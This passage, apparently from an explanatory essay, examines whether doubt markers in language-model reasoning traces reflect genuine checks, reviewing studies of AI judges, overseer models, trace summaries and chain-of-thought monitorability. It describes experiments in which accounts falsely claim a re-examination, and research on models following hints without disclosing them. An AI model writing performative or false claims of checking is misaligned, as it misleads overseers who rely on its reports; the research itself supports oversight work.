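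They also resampled the traces step by step. At least one step clearly changed the chance of the final answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. In one example, nearly every continuation reached the same answer from the first step onward, although the model still wrote out its reasoning. An expression of doubt in such a trace would be poor evidence that the model might give a different answer.

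### Whether a check took place

A reader can easily test part of this inference by reading on. In the pencil trace, the model writes that 10 × 4 is 40 and 7 × 4 is 28, which is visibly a second calculation of 17 × 4. When OLMo-3 writes "Wait, 2 is 2/1", there is no comparable check. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro warn that keyword detectors often count hedging or wordiness as a real change in reasoning, so their own detector also required a change of plan.

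A reader can see that the model wrote out a check, but not whether the answer depended on it. As the altered-step experiments showed, a model can write a correct check and still give the wrong answer. It can also write a check that could have changed the answer but instead confirms what the model had already written.

Du and colleagues tested whether language models can identify consequential reasoning steps from the text. They had four models rate every step in traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its long-reasoning mode off, and compared the ratings with resampling results. Only 1.8% of steps were consequential. The best model did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the resampling.

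They then trained models for the task. The table shows the share of these models' top-rated steps (the top 0.5% by importance) that were actually consequential, and the highest share possible given the noise.

| Final answer | Steps rated most important that were consequential (%) | Highest achievable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60 | 61–62 |
| Right | 8–16 | 72 |

The good result for wrong answers may be partly due to an easy clue, since the step that mattered in many of those traces was the one where the model announced its answer. For right answers, even a trained reader mostly failed to find the steps that mattered, and these are the traces where a person would most like to know whether a re-check prevented a mistake.

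AI judges can go wrong on the simpler question of whether a sentence revises anything. In the audit of OLMo-3 described earlier, the judge that reversed the experts' trend agreed with them moderately well on individual sentences (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But its mistakes were uneven, because it marked far too many revisions in the early model's text. The judge that got the direction of the trend right agreed with the experts only slightly better, at 0.71.

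*TrigReason* reports even wider disagreement. Four large models scored the same trace on a scale from 0 to 9, and their average scores ranged from 1.87 to 8.93. On three problems, QwQ-32B rejected between 50.1% and 80.9% of the steps in a smaller model's successful traces, and up to 63.7% of the steps in its own traces. Some of those rejections may have been justified, because a trace can reach the right answer after a wrong step. But the spread in average scores shows that a result can depend on which model a researcher uses as the judge.

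### How claims of checking sway an overseer

Developers also use AI models as overseers to decide whether to accept another model's work. In a controlled test, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that traces full of careful-sounding checks made overseers less trusting, contrary to the worry that such traces would make them too trusting.

The researchers had five models act as overseers and check 19 restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and the overseers could see customer reviews. In half of the cases, the restaurant broke one requirement, and one of the reviews always revealed this. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed only the account of how an assistant had chosen the restaurant.

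The four versions were no account, a short summary, a detailed walk through each requirement, and the detailed version with an added claim to have re-examined the requirement at issue. In the faulty cases, that claim was false. The table gives the results for reviews that didn't name the restaurant they described. A false alarm here means rejecting a good recommendation.

| Account shown to the overseer | Bad recommendations rejected (%) | Good recommendations rejected (%) |
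|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 39 |
| Short summary | 99 | 50 |
| Detailed | 100 | 60 |
| Detailed, with the added claim | 100 | 60 |

The overseers caught errors about as well as before, but they lowered their threshold for rejecting work and so rejected more good recommendations. If one recommendation in ten were bad, a rejected recommendation would have a 22% chance of being faulty when it came without an account, and a 16% chance when it came with a detailed one.

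The effect varied greatly between models. One of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected 58% of good recommendations without an account and 96% with the most elaborate one, and it was just as confident in its mistaken rejections as in its correct approvals. The rejection rates of two of Anthropic's Claude models rose by only 8 and 11 points, which may have been chance.

About 60% of the mistaken rejections cited the missing restaurant names. Adding the names removed that complaint and sharply reduced false alarms, but in three models false alarms still increased as the account became more detailed.

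Chen and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of claims of checking from the effect of length, though they conclude that the overseers were reacting to the claims. The detailed account is longer than the summary and also contains more such claims, and the false-alarm rate didn't rise further when the final version added another claim.

The result also has limits as evidence about expressed doubt. The accounts came from templates and expressed no doubt, so they were more like a polished report than a raw trace. The errors were always visible, so a persuasive account could do little to hide them. The experiment does show that text about checking can change an overseer's decision when the work itself is the same.

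A person who reads "Wait, let me check" may take it as a warning and look more closely, or take it as proof of care and look less closely. Chen and colleagues tested no human reviewers, but they cite earlier research in which explanations sometimes helped people judge when to rely on an AI system and sometimes made them overconfident without improving their decisions.

### Summaries in place of traces

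Many of these methods need the full reasoning trace. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly because their complete traces were available. Other commercial models return only a summary of their reasoning, which can leave out expressions of doubt.

*SELFDOUBT* found no hedging in 35.4% of responses from models that return summaries, compared with 17.7% from models that return raw traces. The paper attributes the difference to the summaries, which are shorter and contain fewer doubt markers. Because the two groups contain different models, some of the gap may reflect differences in how the models reason.

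The OLMo-3 figures show how a summary would weaken the evidence. If a summary kept a random half of the trained model's "waits" and left everything else in place, a step followed by a "wait" would still have a 24% chance of being wrong. But a step without a "wait" after it would have a 7% chance of being wrong instead of 4%, because the summary would have removed the "wait" after some of those steps.

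Summaries of a model's reasoning omit words selectively. A summary might keep only the doubts that led to a correction, in which case an expression of doubt would be more informative there than in the original reasoning. It might also reduce a real check to a phrase such as "I verified the result", which leaves the reader nothing to examine. Anyone using expressions of doubt in summaries would have to measure separately how they relate to errors.

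### The case for reading traces anyway

Reasoning traces can still be useful for oversight. Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading them can reveal some harmful plans before a model acts on them, although they consider the opportunity fragile and the method imperfect. Their argument depends largely on the need for long chains of computation to pass through the written text, and it doesn't require "wait" to express sincere doubt. For example, a monitor can detect a plan to delete a file even if every "hmm" around the plan is habit.

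The evidence since then is mixed. Du and colleagues cite work showing that models often follow a hint in the question without mentioning it in the trace, and other work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task. The second finding suggests that readers should trust a trace more on problems the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. The commitment-boundary and probe experiments support this, since on easy questions the answer is often available early.

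*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures how suitable traces are for monitoring by scoring them from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. The paper scores only traces from tasks that the model solved.

Those scores can't show whether doubt is performative. "Wait, is that right?" is legible, and a redundant re-check doesn't lower coverage. The pencil trace would score well on both even if the model had computed 408 internally before writing anything. The scores are more useful for spotting problems such as traces that become unreadable or start leaving out steps.

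Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text, which could help an overseer check the doubt a model writes against what its activations appear to contain.

Someone also has to interpret a translation of this kind. If it described the pencil model as unsure at 398, an overseer would still want to know whether the model's continuations from that point were split between 398 and 408, and whether the same description appeared when they weren't.
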